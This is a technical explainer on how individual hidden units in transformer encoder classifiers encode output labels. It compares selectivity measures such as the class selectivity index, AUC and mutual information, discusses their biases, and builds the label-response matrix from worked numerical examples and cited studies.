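# How individual hidden units in transformer encoders encode output labels: measuring class selectivity

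## Hidden units, output labels and what it means for a unit to be selective

A transformer encoder classifier is a neural network that takes a whole input at once, such as an image or a sentence, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Its layers turn the input into vectors of a few hundred numbers, and a small final layer, the classifier head, computes the label from them. Each coordinate of these vectors is a hidden unit. A unit may take high values mainly for inputs with one label, mainly for inputs with any of a few labels, or to some degree for nearly all inputs. Class selectivity is how much a unit's values differ between labels or, in the strict sense, how much the unit favours a single label.

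### From neurons to units

The question of what makes a unit selective came from physiology. *Wider Than the Sky*, a review of research on the sensory cortex, recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed microelectrodes in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s and found cells that responded to lines at particular angles. The standard tool for describing such cells is the tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Physiologists commonly label a neuron by the stimulus at the peak of its curve, and for some neurons such a label seems to fit. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* describes cells in the medial temporal lobe that fire selectively to faces, animals, objects or scenes, including a few that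 respond to strikingly different pictures of the same subject.

Researchers who study artificial networks also describe units by what they respond to, using vocabulary from neuroscience. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined the units of VGG-M, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each unit, they collected the image patches that activated it most and counted how many classes were needed to account for them. For some units, the patches came almost entirely from one class, such as ladybugs for a unit in the fifth convolutional layer and digital clocks for a unit as early as the second. They connected high selectivity with what neuroscientists call a localist code, in which one cell stands for one thing, and low selectivity with a distributed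 code, in which a pattern across many cells stands for one thing.

A physics group at Bar-Ilan University then studied the question in transformers. Koresh, Gross and colleagues measured single units in an image classifier (*Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, 2025), and Rosner, Gross and colleagues did the same in a language model (*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, 2026). Both papers call a unit a "node".

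### One image through the encoder

The image classifier is CCT-7/3x1, a compact convolutional transformer that Hassani, Walton and colleagues designed for small datasets (*Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers*, 2021). Its name refers to its seven transformer blocks and the one convolutional layer with 3×3 filters that precedes them. It has about 3.8 million parameters.

Its main test is CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the 100 labels, each with 500 training and 100 test images, and groups them into 20 super-classes of five. "Aquatic mammals", for instance, covers beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. The groups are rough (Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables), which matters when interpreting a unit that responds to several labels from one group. Hassani and colleagues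 and Koresh and colleagues both trained CCT-7/3x1 for 300 passes through the training data, and in both cases it labelled about 81% of images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing.

The first step converts the image into tokens, the vectors that a transformer processes. In CCT-7/3x1, 256 filters pass over the image, a function called ReLU sets their negative outputs to zero, and a pooling step keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. This leaves 256 tokens, one for each position on a 16-by-16 grid. Each token is a vector of 256 numbers, one for each unit, and it is a coincidence that the number of units equals the number of tokens. A positional embedding then adds information to each token about its position in the image.

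The tokens now go through seven blocks of identical design. Each block has two parts, attention and a feedforward layer. Before each part, layer normalization gives every token's vector a standard mean and spread.

In attention, the tokens exchange information. Linear maps compute three vectors from every token $t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. Four attention heads do this in parallel, each with 64 units of its own, and the output of head $h$ for token $t$ is

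$$o^{(h)}_t=\sum_s \alpha^{(h)}_{ts}\,v^{(h)}_s,\qquad \alpha^{(h)}_{ts}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q^{(h)}_t\cdot k^{(h)}_s}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Laid end to end, the four outputs make 256 numbers per token. A linear layer called the projection mixes them, and a residual connection, also called a skip connection, adds the result to the vector that entered the attention part.

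The feedforward part handles each token separately. A first linear layer, Linear1, expands the 256 numbers to 512. An activation function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and pushes negative ones towards zero, acts on each of the 512. A second layer, Linear2, brings them back to 256, and another residual connection adds the outcome to what was there before. With $x$ for a token's vector on entry, LN for layer normalization, and the additive constants left out, the block computes

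$$x' = x + W_O\,[\,o^{(1)};o^{(2)};o^{(3)};o^{(4)}\,],\qquad x'' = x' + W_2\,\operatorname{GELU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(x')\big).$$

After the seventh block the image is still 256 vectors, and the classifier needs one. CCT uses sequence pooling: a small linear layer gives every token a score, softmax turns the scores into weights $w_t$, and unit $k$ of the pooled vector is the weighted average $z_k=\sum_t w_t\,x_{t,k}$. (Many other transformer classifiers follow the language model BERT instead. They send an extra "class token" through all the blocks and take the label from that token alone.) The head then computes one score per label,

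$$s_j=b_j+\sum_k W_{jk}\,z_k ,$$

and the label with the highest score is the answer. Each unit therefore has exactly 100 weights, one to each label, and adds $W_{jk}z_k$ to the score of label $j$.

Sequence pooling complicates studying a unit in isolation, because the weights $w_t$ depend on all 256 units of every token. Even if a researcher disconnects all the other units from the head, they still influence the remaining unit's pooled value.

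### The other datasets and the language model

Koresh and colleagues repeated part of their work on Flowers-102 with a related model, CCT-7/7x2, which has two convolutional layers before the same seven blocks. The dataset, Nilsback and Zisserman's *Oxford 102 Category Flower Dataset* (2024), contains 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower common in the United Kingdom. Each category has between 40 and 258 images, so the average for one label can be based on several times as many images as the average for another.

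The language model, BERT-6, is a six-block version of BERT. Its input is always 128 tokens long, with padding in the unused positions. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a vocabulary of 30,522, and is represented by a vector of 768 numbers. Each attention layer has twelve heads of 64 units. Rosner and colleagues first trained the model to fill in masked words in 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, then to classify the sentences of FewRel.

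FewRel (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) consists of 70,000 Wikipedia sentences, 700 for each of 100 relations. Each sentence has two marked entities, and its label is the relation between them. For example, "London is the capital of the U.K." has the label capital_of. Wording can vary widely within a label. The label educated_at applies to a man who "graduated from Amherst College", but it also links Steve Jobs to Reed College in a sentence about a professor who taught him there. A unit that tracked only the word "graduated" would therefore miss some sentences with that label. Han and colleagues built the dataset to test learning from a few examples, with 64 relations for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Rosner and colleagues use it for ordinary classification with 64 labels, each with 630 training sentences and 70 test sentences.

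### Three places to read a unit

"A unit in block seven" is an incomplete description, because a block holds several vectors, and their coordinates differ in kind.

| Where | Units per token in CCT-7/3x1 | What produces the value | Nonlinear function on each unit by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, before the projection | 256 (4 heads × 64) | weighted average of the value vectors | none |
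| Feedforward hidden layer | 512 | Linear1, then GELU | GELU |
| Block output | 256 | Linear2 plus the residual connection | none |

Softmax and layer normalization are also nonlinear, but softmax works across tokens and layer normalization across a token's whole vector. The feedforward hidden layer is the only place where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Such a unit can stay near zero for most inputs and rise for a few, whereas the other two kinds of unit vary freely above and below zero. It isn't always clear whether a measurement was taken before or after the GELU. Koresh and colleagues describe their 512 units as "the output of Linear1 (input to Linear2)", which could mean either.

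One advantage of the attention output is that each head has a separate stretch of the vector, so a researcher can add up what the 64 units of one head do. The projection then mixes the heads, which removes this separation. Koresh and colleagues examined heads at the attention output, and Rosner and colleagues also measured single units there, in the sixth block of BERT-6, which has 768 such units.

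Block outputs are the hardest of the three to attribute to a particular source. Because of the residual connections, a unit at the output of block seven holds the sum of that block's contribution and those of all the earlier blocks. The part carried over from earlier blocks can be much larger. Koresh and colleagues found that, after the attention part of the seventh block, the signal from the skip connection was about eight times as large as the signal from the projection. The unit appeared to respond to different labels depending on whether they included the skip signal. A unit's selectivity at a block's output may therefore come mostly from earlier blocks.

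### The class-mean response

The simplest summary of a unit is its average activation for each label. If $a_k(i)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on input $i$, and $n_c$ inputs have label $c$, the class-mean response is

$$\mu_{k,c}=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=c} a_k(i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of input $i$. For the 256 pooled units of CCT-7/3x1 and the CIFAR-100 test images, that makes 25,600 means, each over 100 images. An activation here has to be one number per input, so anyone who reports class means must first settle how to get from many tokens to one number: by the model's own pooling, by a plain average, or by picking a single token. The choice can change the result.

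A unit's list of class means is the counterpart of a tuning curve, except that labels, unlike angles, have no order. A physiologist can ask how steeply the response changes from one angle to the next, but the formula doesn't place otter between beaver and seal. The mean also discards the spread of a unit's values within a label, and with it much of the information an observer could get from the unit.

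### Favouring a label, carrying information, being used

People who call a unit "selective for otters" may mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the others. They may mean that the unit responds more to otters than to inputs with other labels. They may mean that knowing the unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label, by an amount that information theory measures in bits. Or they may mean that the network uses the unit to recognise otters, so that changing the unit would change the network's answers.

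Suppose a classifier has four equally common labels and three units in its last hidden layer, which respond as follows:

| Unit | otter | rose | clock | tractor | Information about the label | Weights to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 bits | all zero |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 bits | not zero |
| C | +1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 bits | all zero |

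Unit A is as selective for otter as a unit can be. However, its value shows only whether the image is of an otter, which provides 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four labels, and because its weights are zero, deleting it changes no answer. Unit B responds most strongly to tractor and nearly as strongly to clock, so nobody would call it a tractor unit. Yet its value identifies every label, and all the classifier's correct answers depend on it. Unit C has a class mean of zero for all four labels, so any measure based on class means would find no selectivity in it, even though it is exactly as informative as Unit A.

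Research on biological neurons shows how the first two meanings can differ. Butts and Goldman calculated how much information a model neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve gives about each stimulus. The neuron fired most at 0°, but with little noise it best encoded stimuli at 37° to either side, near the steepest parts of the curve, where a small change of angle makes the largest difference to the firing rate. The best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak only when they made the noise four times as strong. A later paper on the same problem, *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, states that a neuron's "preferred stimulus" is "not a reliable indication of what information a neuron contributes". The argument from slopes doesn't apply to labels, which have no slope between them, but noise still matters. How much a given difference between class means reveals about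 the label depends on how widely the unit's values scatter within each label.

The third meaning takes the rest of the network into account. Butts and Goldman also examined four neurons that a cricket uses to sense wind direction, and computed how much information the group loses without one of them. At the noise level measured in experiments, the loss was small for wind directions near the missing neuron's peak response, because its neighbours supplied much the same information there. Such overlap is at least as easy to imagine among 256 or 768 units, so a unit that looks selective on its own may be one the network can do without.

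Each method of measurement therefore has to be matched to the meaning it can test. The class selectivity index, which compares a unit's largest class mean with the average of the others, tests only the first meaning. Koresh and colleagues use a label-response matrix, a table of the average scores that one unit by itself sends to every label. They compute it with a new head trained on the frozen blocks, so it shows what a new head can draw from a unit, but not whether the original network relies on that unit. Testing that reliance requires an intervention on the original network, such as removing the unit (ablation) and counting the errors.

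## Measures computed from a unit's activations

Many measures of selectivity require only a unit's activation on each input and that input's label, not the network's weights. An invented unit helps show why these measures often disagree. Suppose that five labels, A to E, are equally common, and that the unit's mean activations for them are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.7. Some measures also depend on the spread within each label, so suppose that the activations for each label are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

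### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for single cells. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class and computed

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average of the others. In the example, the four other means average 0.175, so the index is 0.825/1.175, or 0.70. An index of 0 means that the unit responds equally to all classes on average, and an index of 1 means that it responds to only one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added 0.0000001 to the denominator so that a unit that never activates scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero.

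Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. In the previous section's table, Unit A has an index of 1 but provides only 0.81 bits about the label, while Unit B has an index of 0.5 and provides 2 bits.

The selectivity index and class information can also move in opposite directions across a whole network. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values during training. Units in the networks with batch normalization had much lower indices but carried more information about the class. Part of the drop in the index may come from recentring the values, because the index depends heavily on where zero lies.

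### Where zero lies

The table shows what happens to the example unit's index when a constant shifts every activation, or when every activation changes sign.

| Change to every activation | Largest class mean | Average of the others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 (A) | 0.175 | 0.70 |
| add 1 | 2.0 (A) | 1.175 | 0.26 |
| subtract 0.5 | 0.5 (A) | −0.325 | 4.7 |
| subtract 0.6 | 0.4 (A) | −0.425 | −33 |
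| reverse the sign | 0.7 (E) | −0.6 | 13 |

These changes are all reversible, so none of them adds or removes information about the label. But the index falls from 0.70 to 0.26, then leaves the 0-to-1 range. Reversing the sign also changes which label the unit seems to favour.

If no class mean is negative, the index lies between 0 and 1. If one is negative, the index can fall outside that range, though it doesn't in the unshifted example. Both Morcos and colleagues and Leavitt and Morcos measured units after a ReLU, which never outputs a negative value, so their class means can't be negative. After a ReLU, an activation of zero also means that the unit is silent.

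For the signed units of a transformer's attention outputs and block outputs, zero means nothing in particular. If $c$ is any constant, a unit's contribution to the score of label $j$ satisfies

$$b_j+W_{jk}z_k=(b_j-W_{jk}c)+W_{jk}(z_k+c),$$

so a classifier whose unit $k$ is higher by $c$ on every input gives exactly the same scores once its biases $b_j$ make up the difference. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every input while their units have very different indices. The feedforward hidden layer is a milder case, because GELU never falls below about −0.17, but class means there can still be slightly negative.

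One fix is to subtract the lowest class mean before computing the index. This keeps the index between 0 and 1 and gives 0.32 for the example, regardless of the shift. However, the label with the lowest mean then sets the scale for all the others. For signed units, a measure that depends only on the order of the activations or on the distances between them is usually better.

### Counting labels among the strongest inputs

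Rafegas and colleagues turned their count of the classes among a unit's strongest image patches into an index. They used the top $N=100$ patches and weighted each one by its activation divided by the unit's maximum. The share of class $c$ and the index are then

$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j\in c}w_j}{\sum_{j}w_j},\qquad \gamma=\frac{N-M}{N-1},$$

where $M$ is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold. In their experiments the threshold was 1, so every class with even one patch among the 100 counted, and the weights made no difference.

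An index above 0.6 corresponds to at most 40 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection they used. The index can't be read the same way for smaller label sets. With five labels, $M$ can't exceed 5, so no unit can score below 0.96. With the 64 relations that Rosner and colleagues used from FewRel, the lowest possible score is 0.36. Comparing these indices between datasets therefore makes little sense.

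A simpler measure is precision, the share of a unit's most activating inputs that belong to the most common class among them. Zhou and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2015, which is described in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020). People looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most, and the unit counted as an "object detector" if more than 75% of them showed the same thing.

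Precision depends on how many inputs the researcher searches. With 100 inputs per label, about 32 of the example unit's top 60 have label A, for a precision of 0.54. With 10,000 inputs per label, the top 60 come from much further out in the tails of the distributions, where A outnumbers B more heavily. The expected precision rises to 0.76, and the same unit would now pass as a detector.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses entropy to measure how evenly a unit's responses are distributed over features. For each of 24,576 units in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, it computes $-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$, where $a_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the unit's feature occurrences. Low entropy means that a few features dominate. The units' activations can be negative because they come from the second feedforward layer, but the entropy formula still works because it uses shares,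 which are never negative.

All measures of this kind leave out most of the data. Almost none of the example unit's top inputs have label E, so they can't show that a strongly negative value is good evidence for E.

### Using every input

Psychologists and engineers who study signal detection measure how far apart two groups lie relative to their spread. For label $c$ against all other inputs, this distance is

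$$d'_c=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_{\neg c}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{\neg c}^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_{\neg c}$ and $\sigma_{\neg c}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the inputs without label $c$. Adding a constant changes nothing, and multiplying every activation by a positive number changes nothing either.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a random input with label $c$ activates the unit more than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level. A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, but it means that low activations indicate the label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists units at both extremes for recognising that a text is about size. A unit that responds to words such as "largest" and "biggest" has an AUC of 1.000, and another unit, which a search for high values alone would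 miss, has an AUC of 0.054.

A researcher can also use the unit as a classifier by choosing a threshold and assigning label $c$ to every input whose activation is above it. The hit rate is the share of inputs with label $c$ above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of other inputs above it. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and maximum informedness is the highest value that any threshold achieves. For label A, the best threshold is about 0.55, with a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 34%. Accuracy is much less useful here because even the most accurate threshold classifies only 81% of inputs correctly, and always answering "not A" would get 80%.

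Mutual information covers all labels at once. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, sorted each unit's activations $T$ into bins and computed

$$I(T;Y)=H(T)-H(T\mid Y),$$

where $Y$ is the label, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the bin, and $H(T\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The result doesn't show which labels the unit distinguishes. They therefore added a second measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity, which finds the label whose activations differ most from the overall distribution:

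$$\max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{T\mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\right)=\max_y\sum_t P(t\mid y)\log_2\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)} .$$

For ReLU networks they used two bins, zero and above zero, and found that more bins made little difference. With signed units, a fixed boundary at zero has the same problem as the class selectivity index, in that adding a constant to every activation can change the result. The example unit's exact value provides 0.62 bits of information about the label, and its sign alone provides 0.40 bits. If 1 is added to every activation, the sign provides only 0.13 bits.

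The next table shows the results for the two labels at the ends of the example unit's range. For E, informedness is computed by classifying an input as E when the unit's activation is below a threshold.

| Measure | Label A | Label E |
|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 1.29 | −2.34 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| KL divergence, two bins split at zero | 0.42 bits | 1.17 bits |

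On all four, the unit separates E from the other labels better than it separates A. The class selectivity index compares A with the other labels because A has the highest mean activation, but B's mean is close to A's, while E's is well below the rest.

These measures can also miss selectivity. Unit C from the previous section, which was +1 or −1 for otters and 0 otherwise, has a $d'$ of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, even though its mutual information with the label, computed with three bins, is the full 0.81 bits.

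Rare labels can also make some measures unreliable. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics for judging whether a description fits a unit. In one test they deleted half of the correct labels at random, and in the other they added wrong ones. A sound metric should drop in both cases. AUC failed this requirement, as did the difference between the mean activation with and without the label, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index. If a label covers 1% of inputs, removing it from half of them barely changes the mean activation or ranking of the inputs without the label, so the scores hardly change.

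The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision with the hit rate), intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Average precision, which is closely related to the last of these, ranks all inputs by activation and averages the precision at the position of each input with the right label. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision to select units in language models from their signed values before the nonlinear function, at the last token of a sentence. Only the ranking matters, so the position of zero has no effect. For label A in the example, average precision is about 0.48, compared with 0.2 for a random ranking.

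### The same AlexNet units under different measures

Gale and colleagues compared several of these measures on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They ran ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in fc7, the last hidden layer, had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. They found no unit that responded more to every image of one class than to any image of another. The closest was unit 255 in fc7, which responds to monarch butterflies and has an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97. Only 8% of the monarch images activated it more than every image of another class did.

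Unit 1199 in layer fc6, another apparent monarch detector, shows how such different results can come from one set of activations:

| Measure | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Precision, top 60 images | 0.98 |
| Share of all monarch images that are in the top 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of images above the best threshold that aren't monarchs | over 0.99 |

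An index of 0.92 means that the unit's mean activation is 24 times as high for monarch images as for other images. The mean for other images is low largely because the unit's activation is exactly zero for most photographs. But it is also zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch images, and its values for the rest span its whole range.

Gale and colleagues call the measure in the last row a false alarm rate, but their methods section defines that term differently, as the share of *other* images that exceed the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that share can't be above 18%. Both measures describe the unit correctly, because other images outnumber monarchs by about 580 to 1. Even a 10% false alarm rate would put more than 60 other images above the threshold for every monarch above it, so the unit would be a poor monarch detector in practice even though it separates monarchs from other images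 fairly well.

The measures can also disagree about which label a unit favours. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers artificial images designed to activate a unit as much as possible. For unit 183 in the convolutional layer conv5, volunteers saw dogs in these images, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". The mean gives a different label because it is determined by many moderate responses rather than the few very strong ones that determine the other two results.

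Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they accept that this depends on how selective a unit must be to count as one. A single selectivity score for a transformer unit, such as 0.9, is similarly incomplete without the hit rate, the false alarm rate and how common the label is.

### Selectivity and depth

Units generally become more class-selective in later layers, by several measures. Morcos and colleagues found this using their selectivity index in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues found no noticeable class selectivity before the third convolutional layer, where about 5% of units were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had a selectivity above 0.6. Amjad and colleagues found that mutual information rose with depth in small networks trained on handwritten digits. The trend was much less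 clear on CIFAR-10, possibly because many units were inactive.

*DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020) reports the sharpest change across layers. Davel, Theunissen and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks, with ReLU units and no skip connections, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing images. For each unit, they recorded the share of each class's inputs that activated it at all. In the first layers, most units responded to some inputs from several classes. In later layers, each unit responded to either nearly all or none of the inputs in each class.

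To locate the transition, Davel and colleagues treated the on-or-off states of all units in a layer as one pattern and counted how often each pattern occurred. If $n$ of the $N_c$ inputs in class $c$ produce a given pattern, the perplexity of the class in that layer is

$$P(c,l)=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{\text{patterns}}\frac{n}{N_c}\ln\frac{n}{N_c}\Big).$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of different patterns that a layer uses for a class. In the first two layers of sufficiently large networks, it was close to 1,000, the approximate number of test images per class, so nearly every image had its own pattern. In the later layers it was close to 1, so nearly all images of a class shared a single pattern. Perplexity dropped over a few layers, and adding more layers didn't spread out the drop.

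A unit in a late layer that responds to all or none of the examples in each class isn't necessarily selective for one class. If it is fully on for five of the ten digits and off for the other five, its class selectivity index is only 0.38, yet it gives 1 bit of information about the digit, the maximum for an on-or-off unit. A few such units can distinguish all ten classes if each unit divides the classes differently.

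Transformers may not show such a sharp transition. Their skip connections carry early signals forward, and Davel and colleagues found that batch normalization and noise in training generally raised perplexity. Depth affects other kinds of selectivity differently. *IRIS* (Mohan and Naganoor, 2026) measured how strongly units in vision transformers prefer lines at particular angles. During training, the early and middle layers gained orientation-selective units, while the deeper layers lost this selectivity. A unit with little class selectivity may therefore be highly selective for something else.

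### Chance, selection and untrained networks

Every measure that takes a maximum is biased upwards. Suppose a ReLU unit has no relation to the label, and its values before the ReLU follow a standard normal distribution. With 100 labels and unlimited data, its class selectivity index would be 0. With 100 images per label, as in the CIFAR-100 test set, one class mean will be the highest by chance, and the index will be about 0.16. With 10 images per label, it will be nearly 0.4.

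Mutual information has the same problem. For a unit unrelated to the label, the expected estimate is about

$$\frac{(\text{bins}-1)(\text{labels}-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

for $N$ inputs. On the 4,480 FewRel test sentences with 64 labels, two bins give a negligible 0.01 bits, but 32 bins give about 0.3 bits from chance alone.

Shuffling the labels measures this bias. The researcher assigns the existing labels to inputs at random, recomputes the measure and repeats this many times. If the measure uses several tokens from one sentence, they must all get the same label in each shuffle. Otherwise the shuffle treats related tokens as independent evidence and makes chance results look rarer than they are.

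Picking the best unit out of many, such as the 768 in a block output of BERT-6, adds another bias. For one FewRel label, with 70 test sentences against 4,410 others, an uninformative unit's AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.035. The best of 768 independent, uninformative units has an expected AUC of 0.61. Choosing the best pair of unit and label from all 49,152 combinations raises this to about 0.65. With only 10 sentences per label, the best unit for a single label would reach about 0.79. A fair shuffle test has to repeat the whole search for each shuffle and compare the best AUC from the real data with the best AUCs from the shuffles.

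The other remedy is to choose the unit on one set of inputs and measure it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend separate data for evaluating a description. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that two units that looked like JavaScript units on one dataset differed greatly on another. Both were feedforward units from the language model Pythia-6.9B that activated on JavaScript in the Pile, a large text collection. One was a "Rosetta" unit, whose activation pattern recurs in an independently trained model. They then used each unit to pick out JavaScript from a different collection with code in several languages. The Rosetta unit had an F1 score of 0.98, while the other had 0.09, only slightly above the 0.06 of a random selection. Examples of the second unit's activations suggest that it responds to web code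 more broadly.

A unit that scores well on new data may not be special, since other units may do nearly as well. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares one chosen unit in each of five language models with 20 random picks. Each unit is a single coordinate of an attention head, and the chosen unit was selected using a ranking of causal effect. In four models the chosen unit had an AUC of at least 0.969, while the random picks averaged between 0.65 and 0.75. In the fifth, Qwen3-8B, the chosen unit scored 0.665, below the average of 0.728 for units picked at random from all the candidates. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore typical of a random unit here, even though it is above the usual chance level of 0.5.

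*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) finds a similar pattern for groups of units that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) uses to detect false medical statements by language models. Groups of the units with the best individual AUCs beat random groups only when the groups were very small. By about 300 units, random groups performed just as well. Much of the information was evidently spread across the layer, which a ranking of single units can't show.

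Measuring selectivity in an untrained network, with random weights, shows how much of it comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. Untrained units still respond to brightness, colour or particular words, and these may differ between labels. Shuffling the labels can't reveal that this selectivity is unlearned, because the relation to the labels is real. It disappears when the labels are shuffled, so the unit passes the test. When Dravid and colleagues applied their matching procedure to untrained networks, they found very few Rosetta units, and no steady increase with network size.

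Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, used this baseline for their language model, trained mainly on Tamil. Their text sample had 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tamil written with Latin letters, and 2,000 in English. They called a feedforward unit selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activated it most came from Tamil-script passages. In a preview version of their model, 44% of active units met this condition. The share was 14% in each of three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and 2.5% in a Gemma 4 model with random weights.

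The baseline matters because Tamil script makes up 54% of the sample's tokens under Gemma's tokenizer. If each unit's top 20 tokens were independent random draws, about 1.5% of units would still qualify as Tamil-selective. The random network exceeded that share, perhaps because the same few words activate a unit repeatedly. Only 0.05% of its units qualified as English-selective, so the counts for the two languages within one model aren't directly comparable.

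The gap between 44% and 14% is far too large for this bias to explain, and the Tamil share of tokens was lower for the Tamil model, at 45%. The cause of the gap is less certain, because the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data, and the random-weight baseline covers only a Gemma model. More selective units were also not easier to interpret. AI agents labelled samples of units without knowing which model they came from, and found one clear function in 30% of the Tamil model's units and 45–46% of Gemma's.

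## The label-response matrix: construction, threshold, clusters and noise

The label-response matrix shows which labels a unit's value supports and for which kinds of input. It can do this because, unlike the measures in the previous section, it also uses the weights that connect the unit to the labels. Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University introduced it in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning* (Tzach, Meir and colleagues, 2023) for the filters of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. Koresh and colleagues then adapted it to single transformer units and called it the single-nodal performance (SNP) matrix.

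### From a trained network to a matrix

For the output of block $m$ in CCT-7/3x1, the procedure is:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way, then freeze its first $m$ blocks.
2. Attach a new classifier head with random weights to the output of block $m$, and train only this head. It consists of sequence pooling and one linear layer with 100 outputs.
3. Choose a unit and silence the others, by setting every weight in the linear layer to zero except the 100 that start at the chosen unit.
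4. Run labelled images through the network and record the output fields, which are the scores that still reach the 100 outputs.
5. Average the fields over all images with the same label. Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix is the average field on output $j$ for images with label $i$.
6. Divide every entry by the largest entry.
7. Choose a threshold, usually 0.3. Replace every entry above it with 1 and every other entry with 0, then group the labels into clusters.

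Steps 3 to 7 produce one matrix of 10,000 entries for each of the 256 units. With all seven blocks frozen, the new head labels 81.1% of images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the original network. Training sets all of the head's weights together, with no units silenced, so a unit's 100 weights depend partly on what the other 255 units provide.

If the head has no biases, the field on output $j$ is the unit's pooled value multiplied by one weight, and the average field is the class-mean response multiplied by that weight:

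$$M_{ij}=\frac{W_{jk}\,\mu_{k,i}}{\max_{a,b}\,W_{bk}\,\mu_{k,a}} .$$

Every entry is therefore the product of one number for the input label and one for the output label, which limits the patterns a matrix can show.

The five-label unit from the previous section has mean activations of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.7. Suppose that its head weights to the labels A to E are 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.6. The largest product is 1.00, so step 6 changes nothing, and the matrix is as follows, with entries above 0.3 in bold:

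| Input label | Field on A | Field on B | Field on C | Field on D | Field on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.00** | **0.90** | **0.40** | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| B | **0.80** | **0.72** | **0.32** | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| C | **0.50** | **0.45** | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| E | −0.70 | −0.63 | −0.28 | 0.07 | **0.42** |

The entry for E on E is positive because inputs with label E make the unit's activation negative, and the unit's weight to E is also negative.

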